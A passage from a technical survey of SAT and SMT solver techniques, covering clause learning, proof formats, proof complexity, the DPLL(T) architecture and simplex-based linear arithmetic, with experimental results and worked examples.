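GRASP evaluated learned clauses by their length. Audemard and Simon used the number of different decision levels among a clause's literals when the clause was learned, which they named *literals blocks distance*, or LBD. In the conflict from the GRASP papers in the previous section, the first unique implication point produced (¬u4 ∨ u10 ∨ u11). Here u4 belongs to level 6 and the other two variables to level 3, so the LBD is 2. The longer clause (¬u1 ∨ u9 ∨ u10 ∨ u11) also involves level 1 and has an LBD of 3.

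Literals from one level often receive their values together, through the same chain of propagations. If this happens again later, even a long clause with literals from only two levels quickly shrinks to one unassigned literal and forces that literal's value. Audemard and Simon called these two-level clauses *glue clauses* and found that they accounted for 40% of the propagations from learned clauses in runs of MiniSAT, a widely used solver of the time. The average glue clause took part in 1,827 conflict analyses, compared with 136 for the average clause of LBD 4.

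Their solver, Glucose, could therefore delete clauses aggressively. It removed half of the learned clauses after 20,000 conflicts and repeated this at intervals that each grew by 500 conflicts. In a test on 200 formulas with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the original MiniSAT solved 70, of which 35 were unsatisfiable. Deleting clauses frequently by MiniSAT's criterion, recent activity, raised the total to 74 but lowered the number of unsatisfiable formulas solved to 33. Deleting them frequently by LBD instead solved 82, of which 37 were unsatisfiable.

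### Removing one feature at a time

Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, measured how much each technique contributes. They made ten shuffled copies of each of 1,000 formulas from 12 application areas and ran MiniSAT on each copy for up to 1,000 seconds, first with every feature on and then with one removed.

| Configuration | Runs solved, of 10,000 |
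| --- | --- |
| All features | 9,068 |
| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Counters in place of watched literals | 8,409 |
| DLIS in place of VSIDS | 6,932 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 |

Clause learning had by far the largest effect, although the last row also reflects the loss of backjumping. In that configuration, the solver still analysed each conflict, because VSIDS needs the result, and then discarded the clause. Phase saving had a small effect by comparison, and 8,918 runs succeeded without it. With purely random decisions, 7,325 runs succeeded, more than with DLIS, and Katebi and colleagues had no explanation for this.

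The benefit of learning also varied a lot between areas. In circuit testing, MiniSAT solved 965 of 1,000 runs without learning and all of them with it. In bioinformatics, it solved 19 of 300 without learning and 150 with it. These averages therefore cannot predict how much learning will help on formulas from neural networks, which the study did not include.

### CaDiCaL, Kissat and the competitions

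Much current work builds on two solvers from Armin Biere's group, Kissat and CaDiCaL. Kissat is fast but has few features. CaDiCaL also supports *incremental* solving, in which a user adds clauses after the solver gives an answer and the solver continues with what it has already learned. At least one neural network verifier uses CaDiCaL this way. Both solvers alternate between a search mode with frequent restarts, which suits unsatisfiable formulas, and one with rare restarts, which suits satisfiable ones. They also regularly interrupt the search to simplify the formula, for example by finding groups of clauses that encode logic gates and merging the outputs of gates that have the same type and inputs.

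In *CaDiCaL 3.0*, Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) ran several solver versions on the 400 formulas of the 2025 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each formula. CaDiCaL 2.0 solved 307, CaDiCaL 3.0 solved 326 and the 2024 version of Kissat solved 334. AE-Kissat-MAB, a Kissat variant produced by a framework that combines evolutionary search with a large language model, solved 340. CaDiCaL 3.0 solved the most unsatisfiable formulas, with 170.

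AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition with 327 solved formulas, and CaDiCaL came first on unsatisfiable formulas with 161, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula and adds clauses to exclude equivalent assignments. It solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The benchmarks change every year, so the lower total does not indicate a decline. The group's own parallel solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds.

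### Proofs of unsatisfiability

A modern solver is a large program (CaDiCaL 3.0 has 64,000 lines of code), and a mistake anywhere in it could produce a wrong UNSAT answer. Solvers therefore write a proof while they search, and a much smaller program checks it afterwards. The proof is essentially a list of the learned clauses in order, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

To check a clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and applies unit propagation to the clauses it already has. If this leads to a conflict, the new clause follows from the existing ones. Learned clauses pass this test because making their literals false restores the assignments that caused the original conflict, and unit propagation through the same clauses produces that conflict again.

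Pollitt and colleagues illustrate the formats with an unsatisfiable formula of four clauses: clause 1 is (p ∨ q), clause 2 is (p ∨ ¬q), clause 3 is (¬p ∨ q) and clause 4 is (¬p ∨ ¬q). In the files, the variable p is written as 1 and q as 2, a minus sign means negation, and 0 ends a list.

| New clause | DRAT line | LRAT line | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5: ¬p | `-1 0` | `5 -1 0 4 3 0` | if p is true, clause 4 makes q false and clause 3 fails |
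| 6: q | `2 0` | `6 2 0 5 1 0` | if q is false, clause 5 makes p false and clause 1 fails |
| 7: empty | `0` | `7 0 5 6 2 0` | clauses 5 and 6 fix both values and clause 2 fails |

A DRAT proof contains only the clauses and notes on which ones the solver has deleted, so the checker has to search for the relevant propagations. LRAT numbers every clause and lists the clauses to use, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search. Pollitt and colleagues found that checking a DRAT proof can take more than 100 times as long as solving the formula, whereas LRAT checking took almost no time.

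The "RAT" in both names stands for resolution asymmetric tautology, a more general kind of step. A solver may add a clause C that does not follow from the formula, provided C contains a literal k such that resolving C on k with every clause containing ¬k gives a clause that passes the propagation test. Adding C can remove solutions but never all of them, so an UNSAT answer remains correct.

In the main track of the competition, an UNSAT answer counts only if a checker confirms it, and the checkers available in 2025 were formally verified. The proof format affects the results. When the 5,000-second limit included checking by a verified program, the number of unsatisfiable formulas solved fell from 170 to 166 for CaDiCaL 3.0 and from 168 to 146 for Kissat, which writes DRAT proofs.

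### DPLL, CDCL and resolution

The same proofs can be used to compare DPLL and CDCL mathematically. A *resolution refutation* derives the empty clause from a formula by resolution alone, and its length is the number of clauses in it. In a *tree-like* refutation, each derived clause can be used as a premise only once, so a clause needed twice must be derived twice.

A DPLL run on an unsatisfiable formula is in effect a tree-like resolution refutation. Every branch of the search ends at a clause whose literals are all false. Suppose the two branches for a variable p end in the clauses C and D. If both contain p, resolving them on p gives a clause that was already false before the solver chose a value for p. If one of them does not contain p, that clause was already false before the choice. Repeating this from the ends of the branches up to the first decision produces the empty clause, because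 no variable has a value before that decision. So DPLL can never take fewer steps than the shortest tree-like refutation, whatever its decision rule.

CDCL keeps the clauses it derives and can reuse them. On the five-clause formula with the irrelevant variables b and c, DPLL in effect derived (¬a ∨ ¬x) four times and CDCL once. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal proved in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2004) that on some formulas this reuse reduces the work exponentially. They also showed that clause learning with restarts matches general resolution, but only for a modified solver that can assign a variable a second time and ignore the resulting contradiction.

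Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche removed that modification in 2011. If a formula with n variables has a refutation of length L, some CDCL run refutes it in O(n⁴L) steps, the bound given in *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023). In the proof, the solver takes each clause of the refutation in turn, restarts, and makes the clause's literals false until it reaches a conflict and learns a new clause. It repeats this until unit propagation on the learned clauses derives everything it could derive from the refutation clause itself.

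This result requires the solver to make ideal decisions, restart as often as it likes and keep the clauses it needs. Real solvers have no refutation to guide them and regularly delete clauses, so the theorem shows that a short run exists but not how to find it. Whether restarts are necessary was still open in 2023. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* also credits the simulation to Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011). Their paper, *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, describes its own theorem as weaker but not dependent on ideal decisions. With random decisions and many restarts, a solver efficiently refutes any formula that has a refutation in which all clauses stay below a fixed length.

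### Pigeonhole formulas

CDCL derives its learned clauses by resolution, so its refutations can never be shorter than the shortest resolution refutation, which is enormous for some simple formulas. One example is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. Let s(i, j) mean "pigeon i sits in hole j". The formula has one clause (s(i, 1) ∨ … ∨ s(i, n)) for every pigeon i, and one clause (¬s(i, j) ∨ ¬s(k, j)) for every hole j and every pair of pigeons i and k. With ten holes, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

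Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution refutation of these formulas grows exponentially with n. A later, simpler proof uses the fact that every refutation must contain a wide clause, one with on the order of n² literals. A well-chosen placement of one pigeon makes a fixed fraction of the wide clauses true and leaves a pigeonhole formula with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. If a refutation had too few wide clauses, a small number of placements would make them all true, leaving a smaller pigeonhole formula with a refutation that has no wide clauses, which is impossible.

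In Chaff's tests, five pigeonhole formulas with at most ten holes took 97.6 seconds, more than any other family in the DIMACS collection, while 50 formulas of the JNH family took 0.6 seconds. Better decisions or faster propagation cannot remove the exponential growth in solving time for pigeonhole formulas.

Pigeonhole formulas have short refutations in *extended resolution*, which is stronger than resolution because it lets a solver introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. A DRAT or LRAT proof can record this as a RAT step. CaDiCaL 3.0 uses a limited form called *bounded variable addition*. It can replace (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ (d ∨ a) with (x ∨ a) ∧ (x ∨ c) ∧ (¬x ∨ b) ∧ (¬x ∨ d), where x is new. This reverses Davis and Putnam's elimination rule and, on larger groups of clauses, can make the formula much shorter. Symmetry breaking, as in Satsuma, also helps with pigeonhole formulas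 because all pigeons are interchangeable.

Arithmetic gives a more direct proof. Here s(i, j) is 1 for true and 0 for false. Each pigeon's values add up to at least 1, so the sum over all n + 1 pigeons is at least n + 1. If the formula uses a single inequality for each hole, stating that the hole's values add up to at most 1, the same sum is at most n. Adding these 2n + 1 inequalities gives the contradiction n + 1 ≤ n.

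## DPLL(T): a SAT solver joined to a theory solver, 2002 to 2006

Adding 2n + 1 inequalities refutes a pigeonhole formula in one step, but a SAT solver cannot add inequalities. A procedure for linear inequalities can add them but cannot handle an "or", and verification queries for neural networks contain both inequalities and "or"s. Around 2000, researchers combined the two kinds of reasoning either by translating the arithmetic into Boolean clauses or by using a separate solver for it.

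### Eager and lazy methods

The *eager* method translates the whole formula into CNF before the search starts and gives the result to a SAT solver. For formulas about equality, one translation introduces a Boolean variable e(s, t) for every equation s = t and adds clauses for transitivity, such as (¬e(s, t) ∨ ¬e(t, u) ∨ e(s, u)). A formula that compares every pair among 100 terms has 161,700 groups of three terms, and each group needs three such clauses. Another translation represents each term as a binary number, which avoids transitivity clauses but turns every equation into a formula over bits.

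Eager methods can use the best available SAT solver unchanged, but every theory needs its own translation. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) notes that on many practical problems the translation or the SAT solver runs out of time or memory.

The *lazy* method replaces each *atom*, such as a linear inequality, with a Boolean variable and gives the resulting formula to a SAT solver. If that formula is unsatisfiable, so is the original. If the SAT solver finds an assignment, a *theory solver*, which only has to decide conjunctions, checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold together. If they can, the original formula is satisfiable. If not, the method adds a clause that excludes the combination, and the SAT solver tries again.

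Several groups developed lazy solvers between 2000 and 2004. In 2000, Armando, Castellini and Giunchiglia used the method for reasoning about time, and the solvers ICS, MathSAT, CVC and Verifun followed. In most of these systems, the theory solver only checked choices that the SAT solver had already made. Ganzinger, Hagen and colleagues (2004) observed in *DPLL(T)* that eager methods were usually faster on equality problems, probably because the translated theory helped prune the search.

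Their design gives the theory solver that role without a translation. It combines a general search engine, DPLL(X), with a solver for a theory T that replaces X. Cesare Tinelli, one of the paper's authors, had published an abstract version in 2002. Because the engine normally learns clauses, many papers now call the architecture CDCL(T).

### A formula with two arithmetic conflicts

An example problem has the constraints x ≥ 2, x + y ≤ 3, and (y ≥ 2 or x − y ≤ 0). The letters a, b, c and d stand for the four inequalities in that order, so the SAT solver receives the clauses a, b and (c ∨ d). In the following run, the theory solver checks the arithmetic after each round of unit propagation.

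| Step | What happens | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unit propagation makes a and b true; the arithmetic is consistent | 0 |
| 2 | The SAT solver guesses that c is true | 1 |
| 3 | x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 give x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts b; the solver learns (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) | 1 |
| 4 | The solver backjumps, and the learned clause makes c false | 0 |
| 5 | The clause (c ∨ d) makes d true | 0 |
| 6 | x ≥ 2 and x ≤ y give x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts b; the solver learns (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d) | 0 |
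| 7 | The conflict involves no guesses, so the answer is UNSAT | 0 |

With the two learned clauses, a SAT solver can show that the formula is unsatisfiable without using arithmetic. Unit propagation makes a and b true, then c and d false, which makes (c ∨ d) false.

These four inequalities and their negations have five minimal contradictory combinations. One that the run did not use is x < 2, y ≥ 2 and x > y. An eager translation might have to account for all five in advance, whereas the lazy search needed only two.

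### Explanations become clauses

When the theory solver finds a contradiction, it returns an *explanation*, a subset of the current literals that is contradictory by itself. The SAT solver negates each of these literals and joins the negations with "or". The resulting clause, called a *theory lemma*, is true in every solution of the theory, so adding it never removes a solution of the formula.

Shorter lemmas exclude more assignments. Suppose the worked formula is part of a larger one with 20 more atoms. The clause (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) then excludes every assignment in which a, b and c are true, which is more than a million assignments. The negation of the complete assignment is also a valid lemma, but it excludes only that one assignment, and in a large problem it may contain thousands of literals.

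An explanation is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is contradictory. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006), Dutertre and de Moura say that minimal explanations are critical. They saw dramatic improvements in their solvers Simplics and Yices, which produce minimal explanations, over the predecessor ICS, which does not. They were comparing whole programs, however, so other differences may have contributed.

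A conflict can have several minimal explanations. At step 6, c is already false, so x ≥ 2, x ≤ y and y < 2 also form a contradiction. The theory solver could have returned this explanation instead, giving the clause (¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬d). Either clause ends this search, but in a longer search the choice can affect how much the solver prunes.

The two-neuron network gives another example, where x3 cannot be inactive while x4 is active because those two phases together imply x1 > 1.5, which contradicts the input bound x1 ≤ 1. The explanation consists of the two phases and the bound, so the lemma is (v3 ∨ ¬v4 ∨ ¬(x1 ≤ 1)). Since the query always includes the bound, the lemma reduces to (v3 ∨ ¬v4). The explanation doesn't use the range of x2 or the output constraint, so the same lemma would also hold for a different output property.

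### The theory solver's interface

The engine treats every atom as a Boolean variable and never passes the clauses to the theory solver. The two communicate through a small set of calls, which Dutertre and de Moura define as follows.

| Call | Effect | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assert(γ) | adds the atom γ to the current set; returns "ok" or an explanation of a contradiction | sound, but may miss contradictions |
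| Check() | tests the whole current set; returns "ok" or an explanation | sound and complete |
| Backtrack() | returns to the last state that passed Check | the restored state must be logically equivalent, but need not be identical |
| Propagate() | returns atoms that the current set implies, with an explanation for each | sound, but may miss implied atoms |

All reported contradictions and implications must be real, because a false one would add an incorrect clause and could lead to a wrong UNSAT answer. Assert can miss a contradiction, because Check will find it later. Check must be complete, because the engine relies on it before answering SAT. An engine can therefore assert several atoms with quick tests and then call Check once. For linear arithmetic, Check usually runs a form of the simplex method. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that the full test is necessary only when the SAT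 solver has found a complete Boolean solution.

The 2004 interface had five operations: Initialize, SetTrue, IsTrue?, Backtrack and Explanation. SetTrue asserted a literal and returned newly implied ones, and the engine requested explanations separately. Ganzinger and colleagues expected that developers could adapt existing SAT solvers to such an interface with little work. A later standard, IPASIR-UP, serves this purpose.

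Most SAT techniques, including watched literals, VSIDS and restarts, work in DPLL(T) almost unchanged, but the pure literal rule can produce wrong answers. Suppose a Boolean variable p replaces d in the worked formula, so that the last clause is (c ∨ p). The formula is satisfiable with p true and c false. But because c occurs only without negation, the rule could make it true permanently. The solver would then wrongly report UNSAT, because c conflicts arithmetically with a and b.

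### Theory propagation

In the worked run, the SAT solver guessed c although a and b already ruled it out. Together, x ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3 imply y ≤ 1, which makes c (y ≥ 2) false, and x − y ≥ 1, which makes d (x − y ≤ 0) false. If the engine calls Propagate after asserting a and b, the theory solver can return both ¬c and ¬d. The clause (c ∨ d) is then false at level 0, so the answer is UNSAT without a decision. Even if Propagate finds only ¬c, unit propagation makes d true and Check finds the contradiction, again without a decision.

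Armando and colleagues had suggested this kind of propagation in 2000 but thought it required too much computation. The usual way to find implied literals was to take each unassigned atom, assert its negation and look for a contradiction. Some theories have much faster methods. In *difference logic*, every atom has the form u − v ≤ k, which a solver can represent as an edge of length k between u and v in a graph. The atoms u − v ≤ 2 and v − w ≤ 3 form a path of length 5, so they imply u − w ≤ 5 and weaker atoms such as u − w ≤ 7. A shortest-path algorithm finds these consequences. In *DPLL(T) with Exhaustive Theory Propagation and its Application to Difference Logic* (2005), Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras had the theory solver return every implied atom and found that the benefits far outweighed the extra computation.

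That result does not extend to general linear arithmetic. Dutertre and de Moura ran Simplics with three levels of propagation on a collection of real-arithmetic problems. Complete propagation took too much computation, and no propagation was also a poor choice. A faster method that missed some implied atoms worked best.

Conflict analysis needs a reason for each propagated literal it reaches, including those from the theory solver. MathSAT added a lemma as the reason each time its theory solver propagated a literal. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that few such lemmas were useful, because theory propagations were on average about 250 times more frequent than conflict-analysis steps that needed an explanation. The ratio was between 20 and 1,500 for almost all problems. Their engine therefore requests an explanation only when conflict analysis reaches the literal.

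Requesting explanations late can make them circular. Suppose y ≥ 3 and x ≥ y imply x ≥ 3, which then forces x ≥ 4 through a clause. If the engine later requests a reason for x ≥ 3, the theory solver could return x ≥ 4. It is true that x ≥ 4 implies x ≥ 3, but x ≥ 4 was itself derived from x ≥ 3, so conflict analysis could loop. To prevent this, an explanation may contain only literals assigned before the literal it explains.

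### The transition rules

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe DPLL(T) as a set of rules that change a state. The state consists of the current set of clauses F and the current assignment M, an ordered list of literals with the guesses marked.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UnitPropagate | a clause has one unassigned literal and all its others are false | add that literal to M |
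| Decide | a literal of F is unassigned | add it to M as a guess |
| TheoryPropagate | M implies an unassigned literal of F in the theory | add that literal to M |
| T-Learn | a clause follows from F in the theory and uses only atoms from F or M | add the clause to F |
| T-Forget | a clause follows from the rest of F in the theory | remove the clause |
| T-Backjump | a clause is false and M contains a guess | undo part of M and add a literal that a backjump clause forces |
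| Fail | a clause is false and M contains no guess | answer UNSAT |
| Restart | none | empty M |

The *backjump clause* corresponds to CDCL's asserting clause, and conflict analysis finds it in the same way, but it only has to follow from F in the theory. T-Learn adds the explanation of an arithmetic contradiction as a clause whose literals are all false, and then either T-Backjump or Fail applies, as with a Boolean contradiction.

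The solver's answers are correct because two properties hold after every step. First, F keeps exactly the same solutions, since the solver adds or removes only clauses that follow from the others in the theory. Second, every literal in M that is not a guess follows from F, the theory and the earlier guesses. When Fail applies, M contains no guesses, so all of M follows from the formula. M also makes a clause false, so the formula has no solution. If every atom has a value in M, no clause is false and Check succeeds, then M satisfies the formula.

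The dictionary-order argument for CDCL also shows that DPLL(T) terminates, because TheoryPropagate adds a literal to the current level just as unit propagation does. T-Learn and T-Forget leave the assignment M unchanged, so the solver must not apply only those two rules forever. Restarts require a further condition, such as Chaff's growing intervals. Between restarts, every step other than learning or forgetting produces a new assignment. Since there are finitely many atoms, there are finitely many assignments, so the intervals cannot keep growing and the search must end.

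The proof shows that a solver can delete each theory lemma right after the backjump and still terminate with the correct answer. Solvers keep some lemmas because they often prevent the same arithmetic conflict from recurring later in the search.

### Splitting on demand

The interface requires Check to decide any conjunction, but in some theories a single atom can imply a disjunction. In the theory of arrays, for example, suppose a program writes the value v at position i of an array A and then reads position j. If the result equals the old value of A at j, then either i ≠ j or A already contained v at position i. A theory solver for arrays may have to try many combinations of such cases, which requires a second search procedure alongside the SAT solver's.

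In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories* (2006), Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed that the theory solver return the case split as a clause. For the array, the clause has three literals: the value read differs from the old value, i ≠ j, or A already contained v at i. The SAT solver can then decide on these literals and learn from conflicts that involve them. The theory solver needs to recognise a contradiction only after the SAT solver has made all the requested splits.

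The atom i = j might not occur in the original formula, so the T-Learn rule has to allow new atoms. The termination proof would fail if their number were unlimited. Barrett and colleagues therefore require that, for every input formula, some finite set contain all the literals the theory solver might introduce. The solver never has to compute this set. For arrays, the set includes the equations between index terms.

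Splitting on demand makes theory solvers much simpler but complicates the engine, which must accept new atoms during the search. The paper proved the method correct and left experiments for future work. Katz and colleagues later used the method in Reluplex to split on the phases of ReLU neurons.

### The experiments of 2004 to 2006

Ganzinger and colleagues tested DPLL(T) on 54 verification problems about equality with function symbols and integer successors and predecessors. They compared it with four eager translations, each tested with two SAT solvers, Chaff and BerkMin. BerkMin was consistently faster, and the table gives its total times in seconds, including translation. Each problem had a 6,000-second limit, and each unsolved problem counts as 6,000 seconds. The numbers in parentheses are counts of unsolved problems.

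| Family | Small domain | Per constraint | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | DPLL(T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy cache | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Code validation | 44.9 | 41 | 13.5 | 28 | 3.7 |
| DLX processor | 10.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 1.2 |
| Elf processor | 5,882 | 12,021 (2) | 941 | 3,182 | 575 |
| Out-of-order, rf | 18,211 (2) | 7,453 (1) | 7,524 (1) | 10,626 (1) | 6,385 |
| Out-of-order, tag | 247 | 510 | 612 | 6,918 | 1,979 |
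| Load-store processor | 51.4 | 6,034 (1) | 79.6 | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Cache coherence | 4,151 | 18,257 (3) | 18,257 (3) | 209 | 3,601 |
| Two queues | 407 | 18,028 (3) | 18,019 (3) | 793 | 73.6 |

DPLL(T) solved every problem and was the fastest on six of the nine families. Its engine was more than ten times slower than Chaff on purely Boolean problems, so its advantage must have come from how it used the theory. Clause learning did not always explain this advantage, since Ganzinger and colleagues switched it off for the "two queues" family. They expected eager methods to outperform DPLL(T) on problems where the theory matters little.

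Barcelogic, a later implementation, entered four of the seven divisions at the 2005 SMT Competition and won all four. Solvers had ten minutes for each problem. The table shows how many problems the top three solvers solved in each division.

| Division | Problems | Barcelogic | Yices | MathSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality with functions | 50 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| Real difference logic | 50 | 41 | 37 | 37 |
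| Integer difference logic | 51 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Equality and integer differences | 49 | 45 | 36 | 22 |

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also measured the effect of theory propagation by switching it off in Barcelogic. They used 20 difference-logic problems of increasing size, and on the larger ones propagation reduced the running time and the number of decisions by orders of magnitude. This comparison is stronger evidence than the competition results because both versions used the same engine. They added that propagation may not save time when nearly all the reasoning is Boolean.

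Another test compared Barcelogic with UCLID, the best-known eager solver, on models of pipelined processors. In one series, UCLID took 3,160 seconds on the eight-stage model and Barcelogic took 15. On the ten-stage model, UCLID exceeded its one-hour limit and Barcelogic took 54 seconds.

None of these experiments covers general linear arithmetic, which network verification needs and for which Barcelogic had no solver at the time. Even so, DPLL(T) became the standard design. *Challenges in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2007), by Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and colleagues, described it as the basis of the leading SMT systems, and *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) still called it the most common approach.

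### Theory lemmas and the length of proofs

The comparison between CDCL and resolution extends to DPLL(T). The proof system Res(T) is resolution plus a rule that lets a proof add any clause that is true in the theory and whose atoms all occur in the input formula. If DPLL(T) makes ideal decisions, restarts and theory propagations, its shortest runs and the shortest Res(T) refutations differ in length by at most a polynomial factor.

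The stronger system Res\*(T) also allows new atoms and corresponds to engines whose theory solver can introduce them. In *On the proof complexity of MCSAT*, Kremer, Ábrahám and Ganesh (2021) likewise describe CDCL(T) solvers as polynomially equivalent to Res\*(T). With linear arithmetic as the theory, Res\*(T) has polynomial-length refutations of the pigeonhole formulas, which resolution alone does not. As with CDCL, however, the equivalence does not help a solver find a short refutation.

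New atoms can exponentially reduce the number of lemmas a solver needs, as the "diamonds" problem shows. The problem requires xn < x0 and, for each i from 0 to n − 1, either xi < yi < xi+1 or xi < zi < xi+1. Every choice of branches implies x0 < xn, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But each of the 2ⁿ choices uses a different set of inequalities and needs its own theory lemma to exclude it. With 20 diamonds, a solver restricted to the input atoms therefore needs more than a million lemmas. If it can introduce the atoms xi < xi+1, 41 are enough, with two for each diamond and one for the complete cycle.

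Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, turned this argument into a general theorem. Suppose every assignment in a set satisfies all the clauses and contains exactly one minimal theory conflict, and these conflicts all differ. Then every refutation over the input atoms needs at least one theory lemma per assignment. They applied the theorem to a program in which N parallel threads each add one to a shared counter. The number of lemmas needed to prove that the counter never exceeds N grows factorially with N, and their experiments with several solvers confirmed this growth.

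## Linear arithmetic inside DPLL(T): simplex since 2006

A DPLL(T) search that needs thousands of theory lemmas calls its theory solver at least that many times, and the inequalities usually change only slightly from one call to the next. A theory solver for linear arithmetic therefore has to add constraints, remove them and explain contradictions quickly. Dutertre and de Moura designed their 2006 solver so that removing constraints takes almost no work, and leading SMT solvers still follow that design.

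### Earlier methods

*Fourier–Motzkin elimination* removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it rewrites each inequality that contains x as a lower or upper bound on x, and requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. For example, x ≥ 2 is a lower bound, and x + y ≤ 3 gives the upper bound x ≤ 3 − y. Together they require 2 ≤ 3 − y, so y ≤ 1. If the problem also contains y ≥ 2, it has no solution.

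The method resembles Davis and Putnam's elimination rule, and the number of inequalities can grow as fast as the number of clauses does under that rule. Ten lower and ten upper bounds on x produce 100 new inequalities. If half of those bound the next variable from below and half from above, the next step produces 2,500, and a third such step produces more than 1.5 million. The solvers SVC, CVC and CVC Lite used this method, but Dutertre and de Moura note that it "explodes on many problems" and that simplex usually works better.

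Simplex, a method from linear programming, searches for a solution by rearranging a fixed number of equations, so the search does not add constraints. Earlier SMT solvers, including MathSAT and the first Yices, used an incremental form of it. They kept a table of equations, the *tableau*, and added a row for each inequality the SAT solver asserted. To assert t ≥ 0, the solver first maximised t to see whether it could reach zero, and then created a new variable and row. When the SAT solver backtracked, the theory solver deleted the row, sometimes after rearranging the table. SAT solvers backtrack so often that this bookkeeping took a lot of time.

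For constraints of the form t ≠ 0, the solver also had to check whether the other constraints forced t to be zero. On a few problems, Simplics spent as much as 30% of its time on this check. Replacing t ≠ 0 with (t < 0 ∨ t > 0) lets the SAT solver choose between the two cases, and with this change Simplics solved six more benchmark problems.

### A fixed matrix with changing bounds

The 2006 solver never adds or deletes rows during the search. Before the search starts, it gives a name to every linear term that the formula compares with a constant. In the two-neuron network, v3 means −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 > 0, which is the same as −x1 + x2 > −2, and v4 means x1 + x2 > 1. The solver therefore introduces two variables:

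- s1 = −x1 + x2
- s2 = x1 + x2

Now v3 stands for s1 > −2 and v4 for s2 > 1, so each atom bounds a single variable. The definitions of s1 and s2 always hold. In matrix form they are Ax = 0, where x is the vector of all variables and A never changes. The SAT solver's choices affect only the lower and upper bounds on the variables.

This form also makes the problem smaller. A constraint such as 1 ≤ x + 3y ≤ 4 needs one new variable, whereas the incremental solvers needed two. All the atoms are known in advance, so the solver can also use Gaussian elimination to remove variables that appear in none of them.

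Each *basic* variable has a row in the tableau that expresses it as a combination of the *nonbasic* variables. At the start, s1 and s2 are basic, and x1 and x2 are nonbasic. The solver stores a current value for every variable, initially zero. These values always satisfy the equations, and the nonbasic variables always stay within their bounds, so only a basic variable can violate a bound.

A *pivot* swaps a basic variable with a nonbasic one. The solver solves the basic variable's row for the nonbasic variable and substitutes the result into the other rows. This changes how the equations are written but not their solutions.

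### The Check loop

When a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver calls Check, which repairs one variable at a time:

```
Check():
    repeat:
        if every basic variable is within its bounds:
            return ok
        b = first basic variable that is out of bounds
        n = first nonbasic variable in b's row that can move
            in a direction that brings b closer to its bounds
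        if there is no such n:
            return a contradiction, with its explanation
        pivot b and n
        set b to the bound it violated
        update the values of the basic variables
```

If b is too small, n must either have a positive coefficient in b's row and be below its upper bound, or have a negative coefficient and be above its lower bound. If b is too large, the same rule applies with the coefficient signs swapped.

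After the pivot, b sits exactly at its bound, but n is now basic and may have moved outside its own bounds. If it has, a later round has to repair n, so it is not obvious that the loop ends. During one call to Check, every nonbasic variable is either at one of its bounds or at its value from the start of the call. This leaves finitely many configurations, so an endless run would have to repeat one. *Bland's rule*, which always chooses the first suitable variable in a fixed order, prevents such a repetition.

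### A worked conflict

Dutertre and de Moura illustrate the algorithm with the same two linear terms, s1 = −x + y and s2 = x + y. Suppose the SAT solver asserts x ≤ −4, s1 ≤ 1 and s2 ≥ −3, in that order.

| Event | Tableau afterwards | x | y | s1 | s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | s1 = −x + y, s2 = x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assert x ≤ −4 | unchanged | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Assert s1 ≤ 1 | y = x + s1, s2 = 2x + s1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
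| Assert s2 ≥ −3 | unchanged, contradiction | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

Since x is nonbasic, the solver moves it to −4 immediately and updates s1 and s2. No pivot is necessary, because s1 and s2 have no bounds yet. The next bound, s1 ≤ 1, is violated because s1 is now 4. To reduce s1 = −x + y, the solver must raise x or lower y. It cannot raise x, which is already at its upper bound, so it pivots s1 with y and sets s1 to 1.

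The last bound requires s2 to be at least −3, but its current value is −7. In the row s2 = 2x + s1, both coefficients are positive and both variables are at their upper bounds, so s2 can be at most 2 · (−4) + 1 = −7. Check therefore reports a contradiction.

The explanation contains the upper bounds on x and s1 and the lower bound on s2. The SAT solver receives the clause

¬(x ≤ −4) ∨ ¬(s1 ≤ 1) ∨ ¬(s2 ≥ −3).

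This explanation is minimal. Without its upper bound, either x or s1 could increase until s2 reached −3, and without the bound on s2 there would be no violation.

### Farkas certificates

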